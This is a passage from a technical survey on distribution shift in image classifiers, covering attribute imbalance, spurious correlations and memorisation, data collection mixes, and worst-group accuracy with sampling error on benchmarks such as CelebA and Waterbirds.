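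Suppose a smile classifier trained on equal numbers of faces with open and closed mouths misclassifies 6% of the open-mouthed faces and 10% of the closed-mouthed ones. Its error is 8% on a test set with an even mix and 9.2% on one where 80% of the mouths are closed. The 1.2-point increase comes entirely from the change in the test set's composition. A second classifier, trained on the same number of faces but with only 5% closed mouths, might misclassify 15% of the closed-mouthed faces and still 6% of the open-mouthed ones. Its error on the test set with 80% closed mouths is 13.2%. The additional 4 points come from the scarcity of closed mouths in its training set.

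An experiment can separate the two effects in the same way. Varying the share of closed mouths in the test set, with the trained classifier fixed, measures the effect of composition. Varying their share in the training set, with its size and the test images fixed, measures the effect of scarcity.

### How far the mix alone can move the error

For a fixed classifier, the overall error is a weighted average of the group errors. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a limit on how much it can change:

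|change in error| ≤ d · (largest group error − smallest group error)

d = ½ Σ |q(g) − p(g)|, summed over the groups g

Here d is the total variation distance, the share of images that would have to switch groups to turn the training mix into the test mix. The shift is equivalent to removing a share d of the images from some groups and adding the same share to others. The error therefore changes by d times the difference between the average error on the added images and on the removed ones. Both averages lie between the smallest and largest group errors, so the change is at most d times the gap between those two errors.

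The limit is zero if the group shares stay the same or if all groups have the same error. Even when the limit is not zero, the change is zero if the added and removed images are equally hard on average.

With only two groups, the change in accuracy always equals the limit. This helps with attribute shift, which keeps the label proportions within each attribute value fixed, so each value has one fixed error rate and counts as a single group. The hypothetical blond-hair classifier from the first section is right for 92.6% of the women and 97.7% of the men. It fails on most blond men, but few men are blond. If men rise from 42% to 80% of the images, its accuracy goes up by 0.38 × 5.1, or about 2 points. Applied to all four groups, the formula would allow a change of up to 0.38 × 54 = 20.5 points. Blond men still make up only 2% of the images after this shift, so the classifier's worst group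 has little effect on its overall accuracy.

### Why imbalance alone doesn't make the attribute a cue

Having open mouths in 90% of the training images does not by itself make mouths useful for predicting smiles. If mouths are open in 90% of the smiling faces and 90% of the others, knowing whether a mouth is open does not change the odds of a smile. In the version of Bayes' rule that Yang and colleagues use, the attribute contributes the ratio p(a|y,core)/p(a|core). That ratio is 1 for both rare and common values if the attribute adds nothing to what the core features reveal about the label.

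Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that attribute imbalance lowers the confidence of predictions for rare values. Their formula implies this only if the ratio differs between values, which requires the attribute to be associated with the label. Without that association, any extra error on the rare value must have another cause.

Chance is one possible source of spurious correlation. Even if half of all people with closed mouths smile, a random sample of ten of them will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a flexible network can learn that accidental association.

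Another is that the network can't fit both groups, so a better fit to one can mean a worse fit to the other. Kim and colleagues show that if training minimises the average loss exactly, raising one group's share can't shrink the other group's disadvantage. They state the result for a spurious correlation, but the proof uses only the two groups' shares and losses, so it also applies to open and closed mouths. More data wouldn't remove this effect, though a more flexible network might.

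An attribute can be unrelated to the label and still change what the classifier has to learn. For example, if even and odd digits are equally common among digits above five, knowing that a digit is above five doesn't indicate whether it is even. But a network trained without any 7s or 9s cannot learn that they are odd.

### Varying the training share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, used this digit task to measure how a group's scarcity affects accuracy. They coloured MNIST digits red or green and trained a base network to tell even digits from odd ones. They then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on their shares. Accuracy on digits below five fell sharply as their share fell, and the same was true of digits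 above five. Both comparisons had the same proportion of even digits, base network accuracy and original group shares, so none of these can explain the difference.

Results on medical images were similarly mixed. On chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same with or without older patients in the retraining data. On photographs of skin lesions, the network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. Across the datasets, neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor low initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether more images would help.

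Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie in the network's internal features. They measure this by the total variation distance between the features of two groups with the same label. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares in the retraining data can change the accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

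This guarantee is loose. The distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between colours, so the guarantee would allow accuracy on the colours to change by some 17 points, but it barely moved. Better evidence is that groups that were further apart were generally more sensitive to their share, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers trained whole networks. The researchers also forced the features of different groups closer together, which cut the distance by about 13%. The slope of accuracy against share fell as predicted, but only from 0.01 to 0.00, because there was little sensitivity to remove.

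### Attribute values missing from training

Reweighting is a common remedy when some groups are scarce in the training data. For each combination of label and attribute, the standard weight is its target share divided by its training share, as Wiles and colleagues describe. If a group makes up 50% of the test set but only 10 of 1,000 training images, each of the ten gets a weight of 50 and every other image a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average loss is then only about as precise as an average over 40 unweighted images, assuming that losses vary equally in both groups. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) warn that reweighting loses precision in this way when a group is severely under-represented.

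Reweighting fails when the group is empty, because the group's weight would be 50% divided by zero and there is no image to apply it to. Group DRO also fails, because it can't compute a loss for a group without images.

When a test image has an attribute value that was absent from training, the classifier must extrapolate from the values it has seen. Wiles and colleagues therefore define unseen data shift to require at least two values in training. A network that sees red and blue squares and hearts can learn that colour doesn't matter for shape, and may apply this to green shapes. If every training shape is red, nothing in the data shows that colour can vary while the shape stays the same.

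Withholding one value of a yes/no attribute breaks this requirement on paper, but what the network sees depends on which value goes. For a smiling task with black hair as the attribute, the simulation could work as follows:

1. Remove all black-haired faces from the training pool.
2. Draw equal numbers of smiling and non-smiling faces from the rest and train a network on them.
3. Train a second network on a set of the same size that includes black-haired faces.
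4. Compare the two networks on the same black-haired test faces.

The comparison between networks matters because black-haired faces might be harder or easier to classify for other reasons, such as lighting. "Not black" includes blond, brown and grey hair, so the first network's training images still vary in hair colour. Training only on black-haired faces would be a more severe test.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* runs a similar experiment with its small CelebA training sets, with gender as the label and a control set in which all combinations are equally common. On average, unseen attribute values were harder than rare ones but easier than spurious correlations.

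The difficulty also depends on which attribute is the label. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label in dSprites and withheld some shapes, every method they tested classified the colour of the unseen shapes perfectly. Not every method was perfect when shape was the label and some colours were withheld. A network can presumably detect colour from a few pixels, whatever the shape, whereas its shape detectors may depend on the colours it was trained on.

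Information about a missing value can also come from outside the training set. Randomly changing the colours of training images creates some of the missing colours. Wiles and colleagues found this essential on two rendered datasets but harmful on images of cells. Earlier training on other images can also help. This complicates the claim by Alloula and colleagues that their digit network generalised to new colours, because the base network had already been trained on both colours and only the last layer had not. When they trained networks from scratch on other datasets and left out one group, accuracy on that group fell more the further its features were from the other group's.

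### Which images to collect next

If scarcity is the problem, the obvious remedy is more images of the scarce group, but a fixed budget then leaves fewer of the others. Rolf and colleagues model the trade-off with a formula for the error on group g, where n(g) is the number of training images from that group and n the total:

error(g) ≈ σ²(g) / n(g)^p + τ²(g) / n^q + δ(g)

Only the group's own images reduce the first term, any images reduce the second, and no amount of data reduces the third. If group g makes up a share γ(g) of the population, the training shares that minimise the population's average error are proportional to

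[γ(g) · σ²(g)]^(1/(p+1))

For two groups with equal σ, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get 25% of the training images if p = 1 and 19% if p = 0.5. Small groups should get more than their population share even if the goal is only to lower average error, because a group's first images reduce its error the most.

Rolf and colleagues varied the share of animals in the training set of a classifier that decides whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or land. The photographs showed birds, horses, planes and cars, and animals made up 10% of the population. With 10,000 training images, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of them, and changed little in between. Training on pictures of vehicles hardly improved accuracy on animals. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group was very small, but a better mix of images would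 have helped more.

The formula also fits the cases where Alloula and colleagues found no effect. If σ is zero for every group, the network learns as much about the other groups from images of one group as it learns about that group, so all mixes are equally good.

The best mix also depends on the goal. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) shows that, in a model with a single feature, equal performance across groups requires sample sizes proportional to the variance of each group's label noise. A group with twice the standard deviation of another therefore needs four times as many images. If the goal is instead to minimise the average error of two equally common groups, the formula above, with p = 1 and σ twice as large in one group, gives that group only twice as many.

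Estimating such numbers in advance is hard. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews from two genres, then used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this gave a lower error on the worse genre than equal shares or population shares did. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost 0% to 82%. Alloula and colleagues advise against precise targets for similar reasons.

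In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate which change to the label-attribute table should help most, instead of fitting curves to many training runs. In their model, some features indicate the label, others indicate the attribute, and both kinds have bell-shaped noise. They computed the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 training tables and scored it on four equal groups. The classifier for the balanced table scored 92.1%, and those for a tenth of all tables scored at least 91.8%.

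Part of this result follows from the independence argument. If both labels are equally common and the attribute is unrelated to them, the best classifier ignores the attribute, so every such table gives 92.1%, however rare one attribute value is. The model derives the classifier from the exact distribution rather than a finite sample, so it omits the effect of having few training examples with a rare attribute value.

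Pan and colleagues found that following their calculated direction raised accuracy on real networks faster than moving straight towards balance. They tested this from three starting tables, chosen because the theory predicted a large difference there. From one of them, on a variant of Waterbirds, repeating images to reach their target mix gave 82.1% average accuracy over the groups and 54.1% on the worst group, compared with 76.8% and 36.6% when images were repeated to reach balance. The corresponding figures for discarding images contain an error, since the worst-group accuracy given for balancing (83.7%) is higher than the average over the groups (77.7%).

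Images of some groups also cost more to collect. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) recommends the collection plan that gives the largest effective sample size within the budget. If each source supplies one group, and effective sample size means the number of unweighted images that would give an equally precise estimate, as in the reweighting example, then the number of images to collect from each group is proportional to its target share divided by the square root of its price per image. If two groups have the same target share but one group's images cost four times as much, the plan collects half as many images of that group.

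Before retraining on balanced data, a developer can check which groups the network separates. Alloula and colleagues did so with two large networks that others had trained on more than a million medical images each. The networks separated the images more by type of X-ray procedure and angle of view than by age, ethnicity or gender. As predicted, balancing the retraining data by procedure or view raised the average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. That result holds only for the groups they compared. Changing the share of white patients can have little effect on a network that would still benefit from more images of a particular ethnic group within the "non-white" category.

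## How a spurious correlation misleads a classifier

When the label and an attribute are associated in the training images, the best rule for those images only sometimes follows the attribute. A simple model shows at what point it starts to do so.

Suppose there are two equally common labels and each image contains two cues. The true cue, such as the shape of an object, indicates the right label for 85% of images in every dataset. The other cue is an attribute, such as the background, which is plainly visible but agrees with the label more often in some datasets than in others. Among images with the same label, the two cues are independent.

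| | 95% agreement in training | 80% agreement in training |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the training data | follow the attribute | follow the true cue |
| Accuracy on the training mix | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the correlation vanishes | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy on counterexamples alone | 0% | 85% |

The clues are independent for a given label, so their log-odds add up. A clue that is right with probability s contributes log[s/(1 − s)] in favour of the label it indicates. This contribution is 1.73 for the true cue. For the attribute, it is 2.94 at 95% agreement and 1.39 at 80%. When the clues conflict, the best guess follows the one with the larger log-odds, so the best rule switches to the attribute once agreement exceeds 85%. At 86% agreement, switching raises accuracy by one percentage point on the training mix and lowers it by 85 points on the counterexamples.

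Below the threshold, the attribute still affects the predicted probabilities. At 80% agreement, the best classifier gives its answer a probability of 96% when the clues agree and 59% when they conflict. If the correlation vanishes, the correct probability is 85% in both cases.

The switch is this abrupt only because the true cue is either yes or no. Suppose the cue is instead a number, normally distributed around +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with enough noise that its sign is right 85% of the time. The cue then outweighs a conflicting attribute only when its value is far enough from zero. The best rule gets 35% of the counterexamples right when the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 64% when it agrees 80% of the time, so even the weaker correlation does some harm.

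### When the true cue is perfect

If the true cue is always right, its log-odds are infinite and no attribute can outweigh it. According to Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, this is true of both standard benchmarks, since hair colour determines the label in CelebA and the bird determines it in Waterbirds. For similar reasons, *Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that standard training has a good chance of succeeding when people label images by what they see, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Yet standard networks do badly on the counterexamples in both datasets.

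Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reproduced the failure in a task designed to be easy. They converted handwritten digits into a form in which a linear classifier can separate 0–4 from 5–9 perfectly, then appended a number with two possible values to represent background colour. In the test data, this number always indicated the wrong label. The more often it had matched the label in training, the lower the test accuracy, even though the classifier could have ignored it without losing accuracy.

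"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" traces a classifier's reliance on a spurious attribute to two causes. The geometric cause affects even the boundary that training would reach if it ran forever, while the statistical cause affects training that stops after a finite time. The paper shows that when both causes are absent, linear classifiers don't rely on the attribute in the kind of task it studies.

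### Easy features come first

Some features are also easier for a network to use than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was much larger than the square, even if that colour was the less reliable clue.

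The models were compared with the statistically best classifier, because some use of a second feature can be justified. Linear models were close to that standard. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function created a bias towards the more available feature, and adding more layers increased the bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a is the scale of a feature and μ measures how far apart its values are for the two labels, relative to its noise, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. Under this rule, increasing the scale of the less accurate feature by about 24% would cancel the other's advantage. This percentage is rough because the rule relies on several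 approximations.

The same bias appears in photographs. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, ResNet-18 became much less accurate on counterexamples as the background became more predictive, while the best possible classifier's accuracy would hardly have changed. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved ResNet-18's accuracy on the counterexamples. In CelebA, the Smiling attribute had a similar effect on a network trained to predict Attractive.

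A feature's availability matters because images contribute less to training once the network classifies them correctly with high confidence. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. This size is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. If the background quickly brings most images to 99%, those images then contribute little to learning about the bird.

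*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that if a spurious feature has much less noise relative to its signal than the true feature, a two-layer network's output early in training depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. This holds even if the true feature predicts the label better.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks learn the spurious feature and the true one at the same time rather than in separate stages, and that an easy spurious feature slows the learning of the true one. The slowdown can be substantial even when the two features are about equally complex. Networks also keep the spurious feature in their internal representation after they have learned the true one well.

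### Memorised counterexamples

Once the network has fitted the majority of images, the counterexamples to the spurious correlation have the largest losses. The network can reduce these losses by learning the true cue, but it can also do so by memorising those particular images. Memorisation can therefore prevent it from learning the true cue, whereas slow learning alone would only delay it.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, used a simulation to test whether a spurious correlation alone misleads a classifier. The spurious attribute agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was easier to learn than the true cue, which always predicted the label. When the examples contained only the attribute and the true cue, the classifier learned the attribute first, then shifted to the true cue and did well on new examples in which the attribute and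 label disagreed. When each example also had its own random noise, the classifier used the noise to memorise the training examples in which the attribute and label disagreed, and never shifted to the true cue. Bayat and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the combination of spurious correlation and memorisation.

Puli and colleagues explain why training can favour memorising even when a perfect cue is available. When a linear model can classify all its training images correctly, continued standard training moves it towards the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every image a score of at least 1 in favour of its label.

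Suppose the true cue is +1 or −1, the attribute is +10 or −10, and each image has 100,000 noise values with a variance of 1. Two ways of fitting 1,000 images, 100 of them counterexamples, then have very different costs:

- Using the true cue alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
- Using the attribute takes a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. Each counterexample then has a score of −1 and needs 2 more points from its noise. Spread over 100,000 values, that adds about 2²/100,000, or 0.004 for all 100 counterexamples.

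The second solution has a total weight size of about 0.014. In practice the total is slightly larger, because the noise weights also disturb the scores of other images, but it is still far smaller than the first solution's.

Puli and colleagues observed the effect with far less noise. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples in which the attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time, then tested it on data in which they agreed 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. They also proved that if a linear model with fewer inputs than examples gives every example the same margin, it uses only the true cue. This supports their view that the preference for large margins causes the effect.

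### The two-part Gaussian model

What happens when the true cue is noisy and the network is large? Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this with a model in which each image consists of two sets of 100 numbers:

core features: normally distributed around y, with variance σ²(core)

spurious features: normally distributed around a, with variance σ²(spurious)

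The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1. The ratio of the two variances measures how much clearer the attribute is than the label:

r = σ²(core) / σ²(spurious)

In the main simulation, the variances were 100 and 1, so r was 100, and the attribute matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. Averaging the core features predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, while averaging the spurious features identifies the attribute almost without error. The simulation therefore closely resembles the 85% example above, except that the cue is graded.

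Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training examples so that all four groups counted equally, which removes the association between attribute and label from the weighted data. The best rule then uses only the core features and has an error of 16% in every group. The best small model came closer to this, with a worst-group error of 28.5%, than very large models, whose error levelled off at around 55%.

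The same pattern appeared in photographs from CelebA. With each group again given equal weight, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wide networks classified every training image correctly but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in the test set, even though their average error was lower than the narrowest network's.

Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the simulation, following the attribute leaves 300 counterexamples to memorise, while following the core features leaves about 480, because they are wrong for 16% of examples. If agreement were only 80%, the attribute would leave 600, and following the core features would require less memorisation. By this rough count, the attribute has the advantage only when agreement exceeds 84%, the reliability of the core features. The log-odds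 gave the same threshold for a yes-or-no cue.

Giving the counterexamples more weight doesn't change how many there are, so it has little effect once a network can fit every training image. Discarding majority images leaves fewer that follow the correlation, and it reduced a large network's worst-group error on CelebA to 15.1%.

The simulations support this account. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when both r and the majority's share were high enough. With equal groups, or with the attribute's signal removed, large models had the best worst-group results. The formal proof covers only a linear model whose training data contain at most about one counterexample in 2,000, far fewer than the one in 20 in Waterbirds.

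Sagawa and colleagues attribute the problem to excess parameters, whereas Puli and colleagues found it in a model with fewer parameters than training examples. The results are compatible, because that model could still fit every counterexample using noise. The problem depends on whether a model can fit the counterexamples individually, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that. Sagawa and colleagues also found that small networks did well only when the groups had equal weight. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

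*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looks for this memorisation inside trained networks and finds that a small set of neurons strongly affects accuracy on the training counterexamples but has little effect on the majority examples.

### Why correlation strength doesn't predict harm

The label-attribute table shows how strongly label and attribute are associated, but not whether a network can detect the attribute. Colored MNIST is the clearest example. The standard network's accuracy fell by 70 percentage points between the training and test data, while the network given the same digits in greyscale lost only half a point, even though the correlation between colour and label was identical for both.

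Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, list three factors that determine how difficult a spurious correlation makes a task: the strength of the association between attribute and label, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information, a common measure of correlation strength, covers only the first. In Waterbirds, it stays the same if random noise replaces the backgrounds, even though the model can then no longer use the correlation. It also stays the same if noise obscures the birds, even though the model is then more likely to rely on the background. Bell and colleagues propose a statistic, K, that depends on the model as well as on how often each label occurs with each attribute.

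They also built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe, with the same number of images in each group as Waterbirds. A simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance. After standard training, the accuracies of the four groups had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about half the 12.7 points on Waterbirds. Some of the remaining spread may reflect differences in the groups' difficulty or size.

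In one attempt to capture the missing information, Jiang and Teney describe each dataset by the availability of the spurious feature as well as the three shares in its table. They call the ratio r a related concept, but r also reflects how reliably the attribute can be read, which Hermann and colleagues would count as part of predictivity.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) directly measure how much a model relies on the spurious attribute. With a picture of a boat on blue water, for instance, they keep the background, replace the boat with the core content of another example, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label. If it does, the model must be using the background.

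### Classifiers that model the whole image

A standard classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop improving once a few features are enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an image given its label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest p(x|y) · p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that this makes shortcuts less likely, because a model of the whole image has to include the bird as well as the background.

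The image classifiers are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the method adds noise to it, has the network predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smaller error. It repeats this with 100 noise patterns per label.

Li and colleagues compared these models with standard networks of three sizes, training all of them from scratch. They used no group labels, even to choose settings. The class-balanced baseline in the table samples both labels equally often.

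| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Class-balanced training | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large. On CelebA, the generative classifier beats class-balanced training by only half a point on the worst group and is almost three points behind on average. Balancing the labels therefore gives most of the generative classifier's apparent advantage over standard training on CelebA.

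Standard networks pretrained on other photographs usually score much higher than this low Waterbirds baseline. In the original Waterbirds experiments, for example, one reached 60.0% on the worst group. Li and colleagues tested a pretrained standard network on CelebA, and it did better but did not close most of the gap. They did not report the same test for Waterbirds.

The diffusion models also relied on a pretrained encoder to compress the images. With a simpler encoder fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still nearly double the score of standard training, and the simpler encoder did better on CelebA and on a dataset of tissue images. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gain over standard training, because larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds.

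To test the explanation, Li and colleagues used a dataset of online comments to measure how strongly each example was still changing the model as training progressed. In the standard classifier, the influence of the majority examples quickly fell towards zero. In the generative classifier, it rose slightly, and majority and minority examples had similar influence.

However, a classifier that learns every feature may still give some of them the wrong weight. In the worked example with 95% agreement, a perfect model of p(x|y) would include the correlation, so a classifier that applied Bayes' rule to it would rely on the attribute just as a standard classifier does. Any advantage over the standard classifier must come from how the two methods learn from limited data.

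Li and colleagues' own simulation supports this. They compared simple linear versions of both methods on data with many noise features, a true cue, and an attribute that agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the true cue was almost perfect, the generative version needed as few as 16 examples to put hardly any weight on the attribute, while the standard version needed thousands. When they lowered the true cue's accuracy to about 95%, the generative version did worse on both the training mix and the counterexamples.

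When the noise features were weak, the generative classifier also did worse than the standard one on both the training mix and the counterexamples, since the standard classifier then had little to memorise. When the noise features were strong, the generative classifier did better on both. In between, the standard classifier did better on the training mix and the generative one did better on the counterexamples, which matches the CelebA results. Computation is another obstacle. With two labels and 100 noise patterns, classifying each photograph takes 200 runs of a large network, and Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to use such classifiers as impractically high.

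### Finding counterexamples after training

If a network fits counterexamples individually, its predictions for them may be fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested this on Waterbirds. Earlier methods usually look for counterexamples early in training, before the network has fitted them, and often need group labels to choose the right moment. Kumar's procedure starts with a fully trained network:

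1. Blur every training image by the same amount, enough to remove fine detail but keep the overall colours and layout.
2. Flag each image for which the blur changes the predicted label.
3. Within each label, treat flagged and unflagged images as separate groups.
4. Retrain from the original starting point, sampling the resulting groups equally often.

The last three columns show test accuracy.

| Group | Flagged in training | Standard training | Retrained with flags | Retrained with true groups |
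|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is about four-fifths of the improvement from using true group labels. The test found 169 of the 240 counterexamples but also flagged 293 other images. Kumar argues that these wrongly flagged images do little harm because the only effect is to give some majority images extra weight, whereas a missed counterexample stays underweighted.

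The flags could also have arisen without memorisation. Blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves a large patch of blue or green. If the network had recognised a waterbird on land by its beak or feathers, the blur would leave only the misleading background, and the prediction would change. The network classified 57.3% of new waterbirds on land correctly, so it must have learned something general about the birds.

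If blurring works because it hides the true cue and leaves the attribute visible, it could fail on other datasets where the attribute is a fine detail, such as the metal token in a chest X-ray, or where the true cue is a broad patch of colour, such as blond hair. Kumar tested only Waterbirds, with one training run and one strength of blur, and did not compare the method with earlier ones under the same conditions.

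## How robustness is scored and where the scores go wrong

Robustness studies mostly report three scores, which *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines using the accuracy on each group. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the test set, balanced accuracy weights all groups equally, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group.

Which classifier is best can depend on which of the three scores is used. In the table, A is the hypothetical blond-hair classifier from the first section, and B and C are also hypothetical.

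| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| Non-blond men | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| Blond women | 85% | 90% | 84% |
| Blond men | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Average accuracy at CelebA's shares | **94.7%** | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.0% | **85.5%** | 83.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 70% | **80%** |

Papers use different names for these scores. Yang and colleagues call the second score "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for an average over the labels alone, which would be 89.6% for A instead of 81.0%.

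### What worst-group accuracy guarantees

Classifier C will be right on at least 80% of any mixture of these four groups, as long as the distribution of images within each group doesn't change. Balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar minimum, because a score of 81% could come from four groups at 81% each or from three at 100% and one at 24%.

The floor is pessimistic, because accuracy falls that far only if every test image comes from the worst group. If blond men make up at most 10% of the test images, classifier A's expected accuracy is at least 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 85 = 81%. The floor also covers only the groups in the table, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the images within a group change, for example if blond men wear glasses only in the test images.

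Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision, the share of images classified as blond that show blond people. With CelebA's proportions, precision is 83% for A, 63% for B and 48% for C. C identifies more of the blond men, but it classifies 16% of the non-blond people as blond, and non-blond people outnumber blond people almost six to one. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. On the datasets they plotted, networks with higher worst-group accuracy had higher accuracy on balanced groups but lower worst-case precision. They were particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms.

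### Sampling error

Nobody knows a group's true accuracy exactly. If it is p, and the test set has n images from the group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 180 blond men in CelebA's official test split, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.4 percentage points at 88% accuracy and 3.7 points at 50%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, reports each accuracy with a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. For an accuracy of 88% on 180 images, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 92%.

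Reducing the standard error to one point at 88% accuracy would take 1,056 images of blond men. Defining groups by several attributes leaves even fewer samples in each group. In the diabetes data used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half the groups have fewer than 25 samples, so their standard error at the same accuracy would be at least 6.5 points.

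The "±" in a results table often measures only the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% ± 0.8 for standard training on CelebA, where 0.8 is the standard deviation over three runs. All three runs used the same test images, so the 0.8 leaves out the sampling error from the small number of images in the worst group. If that group was blond men, this standard error is about 3.7 points.

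Two classifiers tested on the same images share some of this error, so it helps to compare them on the images where they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 20 of the 180 blond men, and one is right on 13 of these and the other on 7. Their accuracies differ by 3.3 points, but 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

### The bias of a minimum

Measured worst-group accuracy is too low on average because it is the minimum over groups. The measured accuracy of the group with the lowest true accuracy is right on average, but the reported minimum is lower whenever another group happens to do even worse in the sample.

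The size of the bias depends on how close the groups' true accuracies are. If accuracy is 45% on blond men and above 80% on every other group, the bias is practically zero. If true accuracy were 88% on all four CelebA groups, the bias would be about one point, since only the blond men are few enough for their measured accuracy to vary much. With four groups of 180 images each and the same true accuracy, it would be about 2.5 points. The bias therefore lowers the score more when a classifier is about equally accurate on all groups.

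The measured worst-group score can fall far below the true one when there are many small groups. The NICO++ task described earlier has 360 combinations of class and context, with about 50 test images each. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on every combination would have an expected worst-group score of about 62%.

Which group scores worst then depends largely on chance. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives an example for coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one. With a separate threshold for each of four groups, the most frequent worst group came last in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely to be worst.

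Choosing the group in advance removes the downward bias, but if that group isn't really the worst, its accuracy overstates the minimum.

Sampling noise can also inflate other measures of inequality between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) estimates how much a classifier's performance varies between groups in a dataset on personal income. The uncorrected estimates showed large disparities in the true-positive rate by race and by age, but after a correction for sampling noise, some of these were compatible with no difference.

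### Annotation errors in CelebA

A score also depends on accurate annotations. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* examined CelebA's annotations in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 images. The researchers compared CelebA's values across 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs. They also audited the 12 attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, checking at least 500 images for each original value.

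| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradicted each other (of 5,068) | Wrong when marked "yes" | Wrong when marked "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | not audited | not audited |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not audited | not audited |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Grey hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
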